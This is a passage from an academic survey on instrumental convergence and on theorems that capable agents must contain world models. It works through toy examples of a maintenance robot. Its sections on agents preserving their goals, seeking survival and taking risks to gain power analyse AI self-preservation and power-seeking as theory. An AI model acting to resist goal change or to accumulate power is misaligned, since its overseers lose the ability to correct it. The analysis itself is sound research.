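The cupboard has the same problem. If it has four shelves, and we count switching off on each one as a separate end state, the workshop is best for only three goals in seven. A defender could reply that a robot is unlikely to care which shelf it is on. This is plausible, but it is a claim about which goals are likely, and the point of comparing permutations was to avoid such claims.

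### An agent with random desires

Gallow grants that an agent's desires are random. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires assign a number to each way the world could go. The numbers are independent, have the same expected value, and are equally likely to fall above or below it by any given amount. If Sia faces a single choice between two acts with different expected consequences, she is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one would kill her.

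Sia's choices become biased when she has more than two options. If the values of outcomes follow a normal distribution, she is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The expected value of an uncertain act averages over many outcomes, so it tends to fall near the middle and is less likely to be the highest. In Gallow's example with three acts, she chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. He sees no reason to think that acquiring resources leaves less to chance, and Sia may find her own choices harder to predict after she improves her mind.

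She is also biased towards acts that give her more choices later. Suppose that each day, for many days, she can either take that day's prize and end the game or wait to see the next day's. She will usually wait, because she is comparing one prize with the best of all the later ones. The reasoning is the same as in the workshop example, so Gallow and Turner agree on this point.

However, the option that leaves an agent with more choices is not always the one it is more likely to survive. Suppose that in each round Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing her and otherwise leads to another round. With ten rounds she has eleven possible plans, and only one starts with the safe option. If she were equally likely to adopt each plan, she would have a ten-in-eleven chance of starting with roulette.

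This example works because Sia's desires can be about her choices as well as their results, so she might want to play several rounds for their own sake. If she cared only about whether she was alive at the end, random desires would favour the safe option half the time. Gallow defends the broader kind of desire by pointing out that an agent that loves calculating the digits of π might not want to interrupt that to disempower humanity. But if desires can be about anything, even Shah's twitching robot has a goal, since it maximises a utility function over its own movements, so we have to decide what goals can be about before we can pick one at random.

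### Does an agent have reason to keep its goal?

Gallow's third bias is towards keeping the same desires, which he considers the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between prizes A and B, or adopt new desires that will make her choose A. If she cares only about the prize, changing her desires never helps, and it leaves her worse off if she now prefers B. If she also cares whether her desires change, there are three possible outcomes, and she keeps her desires in two of them. If each outcome is equally likely to be her favourite, she will keep her desires in two cases out of three.

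An exception arises when an agent can best satisfy its desires by changing them. Suppose Sia wants only to have the left-hand button pressed as often as possible, but she is prone to distraction. If pressing the right-hand button would give her an unshakeable desire to press the left one, doing so is the best way to satisfy her original desire.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goal. They argue that an agent that abandons its goal isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has, because once it changes its mind, it no longer has that goal. In a discussion of the paper, Southan adds that an agent might resist a change of goal because it believed the new goal was morally wrong, but that defenders of instrumental convergence can't assume this.

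An objector quoted in a post on the timing problem replies that an AI may well judge all future states by its present values. Suppose the maintenance robot wants as many machines as possible to work, and will repair ten tomorrow if it keeps this goal but none if it adopts another. By its present values, changing the goal is worse because ten fewer machines will work, even though the robot won't regret this tomorrow.

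This reply seems right for agents that care about future outcomes whether or not they will still care about them later. It doesn't apply to an agent that wants only to act on whatever goal it has at the time. Whether an agent has reason to protect its goal therefore depends partly on what the goal is, which limits how generally the thesis applies.

### Power that helps with every goal

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) looks for gains in power that we can rank without counting goals. He assumes that agents maximise expected utility and describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries the agent can bring about.

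Suppose three things could happen in the workshop, each with probability 1/3, and the robot can't influence which one does. It could gain access to a control panel that would let it raise the probability of any outcome it chooses to 1/2, lowering the other two to 1/4 each. The robot has reason to want the panel unless it is indifferent between all three outcomes. We can conclude this without knowing its goal or how likely it was to have that goal.

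The robot should even accept some risk to get the panel. If it values only one of the outcomes, the panel raises its chance of success from 1/3 to 1/2, so trying for the panel is worthwhile as long as the chance that the attempt leads to a worthless outcome is below 1/3. A robot that would be satisfied with either of two outcomes improves its chances only from 2/3 to 3/4, so it should accept a risk of at most 1/9.

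The panel expands the robot's options in every direction. Tarsney also proves a weaker result for cases where the new set of lotteries only adds to the old one. Such a gain is never worse for any goal and is better for some. Survival roughly fits this description, because a dead agent can't affect anything, and a living agent could usually get the same result by doing nothing. Free information fits too, because an agent can always ignore what it has learned.

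The workshop doesn't fit, because it has no door to the cupboard. If it had one, and using it involved no delay or other downside, going to the workshop would be at least as good for every goal and we could stop counting. Real choices usually close off some options while opening others, and Tarsney concedes that agents will rarely if ever face options that his two strictest definitions can rank. Gallow objects that if power means abilities with no downside, its usefulness is trivial, since birthday candles with no downside are useful in the same sense. Tarsney answers that his results also show when an agent would take risks to gain power.

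For choices with trade-offs, Tarsney assumes a distribution over goals that treats all outcomes alike, but proves that even this assumption can't produce a complete ranking of positions. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A veto lets the robot rule out one of them and leaves the others equally likely. A lever raises one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. If the robot would be satisfied with any outcome but one, it always succeeds with the veto and succeeds 5/6 of the time with the lever. If only one outcome would satisfy it, it succeeds 1/3 of the time with the veto and 1/2 of the time with the lever. To predict which one a robot will choose, we need to know whether robots tend to be satisfied by many outcomes or only a few.

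An agent's behavior is easier to predict if it has a good chance of gaining almost complete control over what happens, because nearly any agent would want that control unless it already expected to do well or would have to give up too much to get it. But an agent can gain power in Tarsney's sense without taking any from others. If several friends are ordering a pizza and will all agree to whatever anyone suggests, each has complete power over the toppings.

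Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others. Thorstad objects that an agent in a better position to achieve its goals might use that position to save the whales. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to nation-states, which may seek power without wiping out their rivals because they give some weight to the welfare of people in other countries. How far an agent would go in seeking power depends on how much it values what it would have to destroy.

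### Which part depends on the agent's history?

Once we specify a goal, an environment and the available actions, we can calculate whether survival or power would help achieve the goal, without knowing where the goal came from. If the engineered, trained and accidental robots all want working machines, the control panel is equally useful to all three. Someone who agrees with Butlin that only the trained robot can have a goal can still accept the calculation, and would deny only that the other two robots have the goal. Tarsney's result about the panel doesn't require us to specify the goal, as long as the robot isn't indifferent.

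To predict what most agents will do, we also need a distribution over goals. Eighteen of the 24 permutations favour the workshop however the robot was built, but to predict what it will choose, we have to assign each permutation a probability. If we know nothing about a robot, we might reasonably treat them as equally likely, then revise the probabilities as we learn how it was trained or examine how it works. Even the scrapyard storm wouldn't make all goals equally likely, since it would far more often assemble a robot that sits still than one that guards a gate.

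## Must a capable agent contain a model of its world?

A robot that has reason to want the control panel still needs to know what the panel does. An agent probably can't reliably steer the world towards a goal without information about how the world responds to its actions. A world model is information of this kind that can be used to predict the likely results of each action. Several theorems suggest that every capable agent must have one, however it was built, but their definitions of a model differ greatly.

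### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), Conant and Ashby set out to prove that anything that successfully controls a complex system must model it. They hoped the result would apply to brains as well as airport control towers. In one of their examples, a hunter fires at a pheasant. The regulator is the part of the hunter's brain that controls the shot, the system is the bird and the gun, and the outcome is a hit or a miss.

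Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which they measure by entropy. The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same. If a hunter hits his target 70% of the time, the entropy is 0.88 bits, and if he hits it 80% of the time, the entropy falls to 0.72 bits. They prove that the simplest regulator that achieves the lowest possible entropy always responds to the same state of the system with the same action.

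Suppose when the bird flies left, the hunter sometimes aims ahead and hits, and sometimes aims at its tail and misses. If he hits more often than he misses overall, he could make the outcome more predictable by always aiming ahead. A hunter whose outcomes have the lowest achievable entropy therefore never mixes actions that would have different outcomes in the same state. He might still mix actions that have the same outcome, but he could always choose one of them without changing the outcome.

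Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its actions are a function of the system's states. This is a very weak sense of "model". A hunter who always fires into the ground always misses, so the entropy of his outcomes is zero and he is an optimal regulator. He also counts as a model of the bird, because doing the same thing wherever the bird is makes his action a constant function of its position. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators aren't models even in this sense, but they call these unnecessarily complex.

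Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) raises another problem with the proof, which assumes the regulator sees the system's state directly. A regulator that merely copied what it saw could then count as a model. We can fix this by giving the regulator only sensor readings, as long as they contain enough information to work out the state. The simplest optimal regulator then acts exactly as if it first worked out the state and then chose an action. But it may not actually work out the state, since a different internal process could produce the same actions.

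### Remembering enough for any task

Wentworth also describes conditions under which a regulator must store a model. Suppose the maintenance robot can listen to a faulty machine only in the evening. The next morning it learns how much each kind of repair is worth, and has to pack either the electrical kit or the mechanical one. The electrical kit earns 1 if the fault is electrical, and the mechanical kit earns 2 if the fault is mechanical.

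If the sounds indicate a 60% chance of an electrical fault, the robot should pack the mechanical kit, which has an expected value of 0.8, compared with 0.6 for the electrical kit. If they indicate a 70% chance, the electrical kit is better, at 0.7 to 0.6. The robot's memory must therefore differ between the two cases. The same is true for any two different probabilities, because some choice of values would make one kit best at the first probability and the other kit best at the second. A robot that has to choose correctly for any values it might face in the morning must therefore remember the exact probability. If it keeps no more than it needs, it will remember nothing else about the sounds.

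In general, the stored information must correspond one-to-one with the probabilities that the evidence gives to each state of the system. This requires four conditions:

1. The regulator makes optimal decisions.
2. Information arrives in at least two stages.
3. The regulator stores as little as it can.
4. The later information can set enough different tasks that any difference in the probabilities matters to at least one of them.

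Real systems rarely meet the conditions about optimal decisions and minimal storage. The condition about tasks is the most useful part of the result, because it explains why a regulator with one fixed job can store so little information. A robot that always faced the same two values would need to remember only which kit to pack.

### The internal model principle

Control theory has a more precise result, the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976. According to the principle, a controller that completely and robustly cancels a certain class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) describes it as the rigorous counterpart of the good regulator theorem.

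If a room loses heat at a constant 2 units a minute and its heater's output is 4 times the temperature error, the room settles half a degree too cold, because only an error of 0.5 makes the heater put out 2 units. A stronger response shrinks the error but never removes it. To hold the room at exactly the right temperature, the controller must keep producing 2 units when the error is zero. It can do this by keeping a running total of past errors. Once the error is zero, the total stays constant without any input, just like the heat loss. To cancel a regular vibration, a controller would similarly need a part that can oscillate at the same frequency.

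The controller has to model only the disturbance, not the whole room, and it doesn't need even that model if it can tolerate an error of half a degree. The principle also applies only to linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes and add together. Ruffini notes that researchers have extended it to some nonlinear systems under further assumptions, but that there is no equally strong general version.

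Ruffini's own theorem doesn't assume linearity. He scores a regulator by how much it shortens the shortest description of the world's output. Suppose a record of room temperatures takes 1,000 bits to describe with the heater's controller off and 200 with it on. The controller's score is then 800 bits. He counts a regulator as containing a model of the world if knowing the regulator shortens the description of the world. Ruffini assumes that each extra bit in a program halves its prior probability. He then proves an upper limit on how probable any pair of world and regulator can be, given the record. In the example, this limit halves for every bit by which the information they share falls short of 800 bits.

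This result implies that regulators without models are improbable but not impossible, so it isn't a necessity theorem in the sense used here. It also assumes that regulators with shorter programs are more likely to exist, but the process that produced a real regulator may not have favoured them.

### Agents that cope with a changed world

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, ask what an agent must know if it continues to do well when its environment changes. Suppose a machine overheats 20% of the time. Its warning light is on 90% of the time when it is overheating and 10% of the time when it isn't. The robot sees the light, reports whether the machine is overheating, and scores 1 for a correct report. When the light is on, the probability of overheating is

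(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69,

so the robot should report that the machine is overheating.

These figures don't show whether the heat causes the light or the light causes the heat. Suppose someone jams the light on. If the heat causes the light, the probability of overheating goes back to 20%, and the robot should change its report. If the light causes the heat, the probability stays at 69%. So if a robot gives the best report after this change, its report shows which causes the other.

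We can find the probabilities in a similar way. Suppose we cover the light, and an experimenter makes the machine overheat with probability q and otherwise leaves it alone. The machine then overheats with probability q + 0.2(1 − q), so the robot should report overheating once this exceeds 0.5, which happens when q passes 0.375. If we didn't know the natural rate of overheating, we could find the value of q at which the robot changes its report, then calculate the rate as (0.5 − 0.375)/(1 − 0.375) = 0.2.

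Richens and Everitt prove that if we have the best policy for every change of this kind, and for every random mixture of them, we can recover the complete causal structure and all the probabilities for everything that influences the agent's utility. If the policies have a small regret, we recover an approximation whose errors grow in proportion to the regret and which may miss some weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* gives the intuition behind the main result. An agent that controls its utility despite many disturbances must take account of whatever directly affects the utility, then whatever affects those things, and so on back through the causes.

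The theorem has exceptions, such as a variable that changes how widely a payoff varies without changing its average, but these require very finely tuned environments. A more serious limit is that the theorem assumes the agent's decision does not affect the environment. It can apply to a robot that only reports on a machine, but not to one that repairs it. Nor does it apply to the mouse on the ice that Kenton and colleagues used to define agency, because the mouse gets the cheese by moving.

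### Goals that reveal a probability

The theorem about general agents by Richens and colleagues covers agents that act on their environment. It keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. The environment must be finite and fully observed, offer at least two actions, and have transition probabilities that never change. Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* extends the result to environments with hidden states if the agent can start again.

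The theorem also applies only if the agent can get from any state to any other. This rules out the cupboard where the robot switches off for good, and any other irreversible change. The theorem therefore doesn't cover some of the environments where survival matters most.

A goal can be a sequence of steps, each due immediately, at the next moment or eventually. The goal's depth is the number of steps, so "Reach the engineer, then return to the machine, then press reset" has a depth of 3. A composite goal consists of several alternative sequences, and the agent achieves it by completing any one of them.

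The agent's policy is deterministic, and its failure rate δ is an upper limit on its regret as a fraction of the best achievable result. For every composite goal up to depth n, it must satisfy

P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(success of the best policy).

Suppose that pressing reset on a stalled machine starts it with an unknown probability P. We give a robot a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can first press reset once as a signal and then start the machine at most k times in 10 trials, or it can first pull a lever and then start the machine more than k times in 10 trials. The robot has to return to the stalled machine after each trial, so the environment must make that possible.

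The robot can't influence how many trials succeed, so all it can do is choose the likelier option, and its first action shows us which one it chose. If P is in fact 0.3, the chances are as follows:

| k | At most k starts in 10 trials | More than k starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 |

As we raise k, an optimal robot pulls the lever until k reaches 3, then switches to pressing reset. We divide 3 by the 10 trials and estimate that P is 0.3, without pressing the button ourselves.

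A less capable robot may choose the worse option, but only if it is nearly as good. With a failure rate of 0.5, the robot could first press reset at k = 2, 3 or 4, so our estimate would be between 0.2 and 0.4. We can recover a model of the whole environment by repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and possible result.

### How accurate the model must be

To find the largest possible error, let N be the number of trials, X the number of starts, and k* the lowest k at which the robot presses reset. At k* − 1 the robot still pulled the lever, which committed it to at least k* starts. Given its failure rate, that option must have been at least 1 − δ times as likely to succeed as the alternative:

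P(X ≥ k*) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(X < k*).

The two probabilities add up to 1, so P(X ≥ k*) is at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). By Chebyshev's one-sided inequality, the chance that X is at least t standard deviations above its average is at most 1/(1 + t²). So k* is at most 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations above the average, and a similar argument shows that it is at most that far below.

The average number of starts is NP and the standard deviation is √(NP(1 − P)). Each trial adds two steps to the goal and the opening signal adds one, so the depth n is 2N + 1. When we divide by N and write the result in terms of depth, the error in our estimate is at most

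√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Suppose P is 0.5, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, so there are 50 trials and the robot succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible robot. The error is then at most about 0.075, so our estimate lies between 0.425 and 0.575. If δ were 0.9, we would need goals of depth 901 to guarantee the same accuracy. We can therefore recover an accurate model even from an agent that usually fails, as long as it never falls below its minimum success rate on very long goals.

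The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.01, the bound is about 0.015, which is larger than P. On these goals, an optimal robot would make the same choices for any probability below about 1.4%, because 50 trials would probably produce no starts. If pressing reset has a 1% chance of starting a fire, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the robot's policy distinguishes this risk from zero. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents with limited goals or some regret need not learn every unlikely transition.

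An agent could also have a perfect model in this sense without knowing what causes what. Suppose the robot's transition probabilities give how often heat and the warning light occur together after each action. The robot can use them to plan for any goal, but, as in the earlier example, the same probabilities may fit whether the heat causes the light or the light causes the heat. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

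### How many goals does it take?

The theorem assumes that an agent is competent at every composite goal up to depth n, although the proof uses only about n goals for each probability. Those goals have little practical use. One example is getting a machine to start at most 25 times in 50 trials, and asking a robot to bet on whether that will happen is nearly the same as asking it for the probability that the machine starts. An agent that meets the theorem's condition must encode that probability, but a useful agent might achieve every goal its owners care about and fail at these.

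Richens and colleagues also consider the opposite extreme, an agent that is optimal only for goals it must achieve with its next action. They prove that we can't use such an agent's policy to put any limits on the transition probabilities. If the robot has one chance to start the machine and presses reset rather than pulling the lever, we learn that reset is at least as likely to work. But the probabilities could be 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.02 and 0.01. The robot only needs to know which action is better, and no combination of immediate goals would require it to know by how much.

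Most agents in reinforcement learning fall between these extremes, because they maximise one reward over many steps. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) finds that if we start with no knowledge of an environment with n states and m actions, learning the optimal policy for such a reward gives us n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. This is because there are mⁿ policies that assign one action to each state, and each is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments.

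With 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to about 46 bits. A full model of the environment would need 1,900 separate probabilities, and 46 bits can record only four of them to three decimal places. So an agent with a single goal must reflect something about its world, but far less than a full model.

### Recovering a model in an experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most 5 states. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience, with 10 agents for each amount. They gave the agents either-or goals with maximum depths from 10 to 600 and used only the agents' choices to estimate the transition probabilities.

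For agents with 500 steps of experience, the average error was 0.171 at depth 10 and 0.155 at depth 600. For agents with 10,000 steps, it fell from 0.066 to 0.031 over the same range, and was already down to 0.034 at depth 50. The remaining error probably came mostly from the agents' limited experience. With 10,000 steps spread over 100 combinations of state and action, an agent tries each about 100 times, and an estimate from 100 trials is typically off by about 0.03.

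Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's condition for any failure rate below 1. The procedure still worked because their regret was low on average. This makes the method more promising for real systems, which are also likely to fail badly at some tasks, but the theorem gives no guarantee in such cases.

However, each agent built an explicit model from its experience and planned with it. The experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from the behaviour of an agent that has one. It doesn't test whether an agent trained without an explicit model, such as DQN, would develop one as it became more capable.

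### Do training and architecture matter?

The proof supports Richens and colleagues' claim that training and architecture don't matter, because it uses nothing about the agent except its policy and success rate. If the engineered, trained and accidental robots all meet the condition in the same workshop, we will recover the same model from all three.

But they also say that such an agent "must have learned" a model, which goes further than the proof. The accidental robot has learned nothing. The storm just happened to assemble it with a policy that encodes the probability that reset will work. Those who think a state can be about something only if selection or learning made it so would deny that this robot represents the workshop. They could still accept the theorem, because it requires only that an observer can calculate the probabilities from the policy.

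Whether a robot meets the condition also depends on its environment. Suppose we move all three robots to a workshop where reset works 70% of the time instead of 30%. If their policies stay the same, our procedure will still give 0.3, which is now wrong, and the robots will no longer perform well enough for the theorem to apply. Whether an agent has an accurate model doesn't depend on its history, but it does depend on its environment, so we can't establish it by examining the agent alone.

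The theorem applies regardless of an agent's history and architecture, but these may still be our best evidence that the agent meets the theorem's condition. Nobody could test a robot on every composite goal of depth 101. We might trust it on untested goals because it practised similar ones, or because we can see that it contains a working planner.

Richens and colleagues also conclude that there is "no model-free path" to general agents. They contrast this with the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't require explicit representations. If Brooks meant that a general agent doesn't need to acquire detailed information about its world, the theorem counts against him, at least for the environments it covers. But an agent could encode this information in its responses without representing it explicitly, so the theorem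 doesn't show that engineers must build a separate model into an agent.

### Is a recoverable model one that the agent uses?

Suppose a clerk runs the robot from a rulebook that lists the right first action for each goal. The action listed for k = 2 is to pull the lever, and for k = 3 it is to press reset. We can work out from these entries that reset works about 30% of the time, although the figure isn't in the book and the clerk never thinks about it. The same goes for a robot that looks up its responses in a table. In both cases we can recover the model, but nothing in the system uses it to predict or plan.

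Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem proves only that a policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. This matters for two of the consequences they suggest. One is that training on many tasks could give an agent an implicit model that it then uses for new tasks. To do that, the agent itself must have access to the model. The clerk, for example, couldn't handle a goal that isn't in the rulebook.

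The other suggestion is to extract the model and use it to check whether an agent's plans are safe. This could work even if the agent never uses the model, because only the people checking the plans need access to it. But the theorem guarantees little about rare events, which are often what a safety check needs to cover.

The recovered model may also differ from what the agent believes. Suppose a robot plans with a model in which reset works 70% of the time, but the true figure is 30%. Asked to choose between at most 5 starts in 10 trials and more than 5, it will choose more than 5. That choice succeeds 5% of the time and the alternative 95%, so the robot fails the theorem's condition. Our procedure would give 0.7, which here is the robot's mistaken belief. But to interpret the number as a belief in general, we would have to assume that the robot has a model and acts nearly optimally according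 to it. Richens and colleagues show that their theorem works equally well with this assumption, but it then assumes that a model exists instead of proving it.

An agent might instead have an excellent model but plan badly with it. It would then not meet the condition, and the procedure might miss the model. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks could still find it. They typically train a probe, a small program that reads some feature of the world from the network's internal activity. They then alter that activity and check whether the network behaves as if that feature had changed.

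Such tests can provide evidence that a network uses a model. Richens and colleagues object that a probe learns from labelled examples, so it can be unclear whether the knowledge is in the network or the probe. They also warn of circularity, because Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that a system that responds correctly to such changes must already have a causal model. This circularity is less of a problem if researchers observe the correct responses rather than assume them, since the network could have failed the test.

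The internal model principle gives a stronger conclusion about whether a system uses its model, though only for a narrow class of systems. When the temperature error is zero, the heater's output has to come from the running total inside the controller. Without that total the room would cool, so the controller must be using it, and it isn't just something an observer could calculate from the controller's behaviour.

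### Models that belong to an observer's interpretation

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove that every good regulator has a model in a different sense: an observer can consistently interpret it as having beliefs. They build on the interpretation maps that Biehl and Virgo used to define agents, but replace probabilities with sets, so a belief is a set of states that the environment might be in. After each new sensor reading, the regulator must keep every state that is still possible, but it may forget information and keep more states than necessary.

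For example, suppose a thermostat's goal is to keep a room between 19° and 25°. The room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools at the same rate when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater on when the temperature reaches 20° and off when it reaches 24°. Once the cycle is running, the temperature is always between 20° and 23° after the thermostat has set the heater to on, and between 21° and 24° after it has set it to off. We can treat these ranges as the thermostat's beliefs.

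We then have to check that the beliefs change consistently. If the heater is on and the room is between 20° and 23°, a minute later it must be between 21° and 24°. If the sensor shows 24°, the thermostat switches to off, and its new belief includes 24°. If the sensor shows less than 24°, the room must be between 21° and 23°, and the thermostat's belief is still "between 20° and 23°", which is less precise than it could be but not wrong. The same check works when the heater is off.

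Virgo and colleagues prove that we can do this for any regulator in their deterministic setting. They start with a set of combined states of the regulator and its environment. Every state in the set satisfies the goal, and a system that starts in the set never leaves it. They then define the regulator's belief, in each of its states, as the set of environmental states that can accompany that state. The proof mostly restates the properties of the original set in terms of beliefs. The beliefs change consistently exactly when the system never leaves the set, and the regulator always believes it is succeeding exactly when every state in the set satisfies the goal.

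This covers every good regulator, including a doorstop. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its single belief, that the door is in one of the acceptable positions, never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this a trivial model and contrast it with a detective's, which changes in complicated ways as the detective examines clues and questions witnesses. They use the difference to explain how simple robots can perform tasks with no apparent model. By their theorem, these robots have models too, but the models may be nearly as trivial as the doorstop's.

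They treat a model as part of an observer's interpretation, not as a property of the system alone. The observer has to choose the regulator's boundary and goal, as in the argument that agency depends on a frame of reference, and also which set of combined states to use. Observers who choose differently can attribute different beliefs to the same regulator. The environment in the interpretation need not be the real one, as with Biehl and Virgo's maps, so a thermostat on a bedroom wall that would also work in a greenhouse can count as having beliefs about a greenhouse. But not every interpretation is valid, because the thermostat's actual workings determine whether a proposed set of beliefs changes consistently.

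Virgo and colleagues can include every good regulator because they allow the model to be trivial. Richens and colleagues get specific probabilities, but only from agents that can handle a wide range of long goals. Conant and Ashby wanted a result that covered every regulator and also implied that engineers should begin by building a model. Virgo and colleagues reject that advice. For example, someone who only needs to hold a door open can use a doorstop without modeling the door first.

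## What must an agent know when it sees only part of its world?

Richens and colleagues proved that we can recover a model from the policy of a sufficiently general agent when the agent sees the complete state of its environment. They left open what an agent must learn about states it can't see. The maintenance robot often faces such states. For example, it can see that a machine has stalled, but not whether the cause is a loose wire or a worn belt.

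Suppose these two causes are equally common and occur at random, and the robot can press reset only once per stall. In one workshop, reset starts 90% of the machines with a loose wire and 10% of those with a worn belt. In another, the figures are 60% and 40%. In both workshops, the robot sees half of all stalled machines start, whatever happened before. If its goals concern only what it can see, the same policies are best in both, so we can't tell from its policy which figures are right.

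Nayebi explains that the original proof fails when the agent sees only part of its world. An option's chance of success is then an average over the hidden states the agent might be in, and different hidden dynamics can produce the same average. So we can no longer infer a single probability from the robot's choice between two options.

### Goals about hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that recovery still works if the goals refer to the true states. For example, the robot might have to bet on whether reset will start a machine with a worn belt at most 3 times in 10 attempts or more often. As before, its first action shows which option it has chosen.

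The robot doesn't need to recognise a worn belt to do this. If it acts at random, it will eventually press reset on ten machines with worn belts, and because the goal has no deadline, no other policy does better. Only the first action matters, and to choose it well the robot must know how often reset works on worn belts.

The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which Cifuentes admits is counterintuitive. Such an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell. It also couldn't have learned the probability from its own sensors, which would give the same readings in both workshops. Someone who could see the belts would have had to tell it the probability, or reward it for betting correctly. Recovery can fail if the goals refer only to what the agent observes. Cifuentes adds that it might also fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly, because acting at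 random would no longer be best.

Goyal and Yadav avoid the problem by recovering predictions about observations instead of hidden states. Their agent can start again, so an observer can recreate the same sequence of observations and probe the agent repeatedly. If the sequences don't match exactly, this adds only a small error.

Cifuentes also allows the agent to choose at random, which can help when information is missing. Suppose two rooms look identical, but the way out is to turn left in one and right in the other. A robot that always turns the same way when it sees the same view gets stuck in one of them, while a robot that chooses at random eventually gets out of either.

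Random choices make a model harder to recover. A robot that tossed a coin for every either-or goal would have a regret of at most 0.5, and we would learn nothing from its choices. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below 0.5. At a rate of 0.2, the robot must favour any option whose chance of success is above 62.5%, so we can still look for the point where its preference changes. With 50 trials, a true probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.12, compared with 0.075 for a deterministic robot that sees everything.

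Another of Cifuentes's theorems needs far simpler goals, but its proof covers only deterministic agents that see the whole state. The goal "at most 3 starts in 10 trials" covers 176 sequences of successes and failures. The simpler goals offer just two sequences, such as starting the machine r times in a row or failing to start it s times in a row. If reset works with probability P, an optimal robot chooses the r starts when Pʳ is greater than (1 − P)ˢ.

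Suppose P is 0.3 and s is 10. The chance of ten failures in a row is then 0.028. The robot will prefer to try for two starts in a row, which has a chance of 0.09, but not for three, which has a chance of 0.027. Only values of P between about 0.245 and 0.302 would lead to both choices.

With sequences of length n, this method's error is of order (log n)/n, whereas the error for random policies or hidden states is of order 1/√n. Ignoring constants, increasing n from 100 to 10,000 divides the first error by 50 and the second by 10.

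### Turning predictions into bets

Nayebi's theorems use tests, so they don't require goals about hidden states. Each test pairs a series of actions with a possible observation, such as pressing reset twice and then hearing the motor. The agent bets on whether the observation will follow the actions, and succeeds if it is right.

Suppose the robot will hear the motor with probability 0.8, so betting "yes" succeeds 80% of the time and betting "no" succeeds 20% of the time. If it bets "no" 10% of the time, its overall chance of success is

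0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74,

and its regret is 1 − 0.74/0.8 = 0.075. In general, if w is the probability of making the wrong bet and m is the distance between the chance of success and ½,

regret = w × 4m/(1 + 2m).

Here m is 0.3, so the regret is 0.75 times w.

We can also use this identity in reverse to infer from a regret of 0.075 on this bet that the robot bets wrongly 10% of the time. We learn much less from bets that are close to even, as with any choice between nearly equal options.

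The theorem of Richens and colleagues requires a minimum level of success on every goal, but Nayebi's requires only low average regret. Suppose the average regret is 0.03, and 40% of the tests are at least as lopsided as 0.8 to 0.2. A wrong bet on one of those tests has a regret of at least 0.75, so the robot bets wrongly on at most 0.03/(0.4 × 0.75) = 10% of them. The tests must include some where "yes" is clearly right and some where "no" is, because otherwise a robot could do well by always giving the same answer.

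We can't infer an agent's exact predictions from its bets, even if it bets perfectly. Suppose a sealed crate contains a working motor with probability 0.6 in one workshop and 0.9 in another. The best bet is "yes" in both. Nayebi constructs two environments with different probabilities but the same best bets for every possible test.

We can recover the probability by offering the robot a choice between betting on the motor and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the robot chooses well and prefers the motor to a 55% lottery but not to a 65% lottery, the probability is between 55% and 65%. With K evenly spaced lotteries, the average squared error of this method is at most twice the average regret plus 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05.

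### What the agent has to remember

Suppose the robot heard grinding from one machine last night and nothing from another. This morning the two machines look the same, but reset will start the quiet one with probability 0.8 and the noisy one with probability 0.2. If the robot's memory is in the same state in both cases, it must bet "yes" with the same probability in both. If it always bets "yes", its regret is 0 for the quiet machine and 0.75 for the noisy one, which averages 0.375. Betting "yes" less often gives the same average, because it lowers the regret for the noisy machine by as much as it raises the regret for the quiet one. A robot with a lower average regret must therefore have remembered something about the noise.

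Nayebi's memory theorem generalises this example. It assumes the agent faces situations that look the same now but call for opposite bets, each by a clear margin. Unlike Wentworth's result about regulators, it doesn't assume that the agent decides optimally or stores as little as possible, but it proves only that the agent must remember what would reverse such a bet.

Memory here means any internal state through which the past affects the bet, so it could be a network's activations or the position of a cog. Something inside the robot must differ between the two mornings, so we learn slightly more about an agent's insides from the theorem than from a proof that we can calculate a model from its policy.

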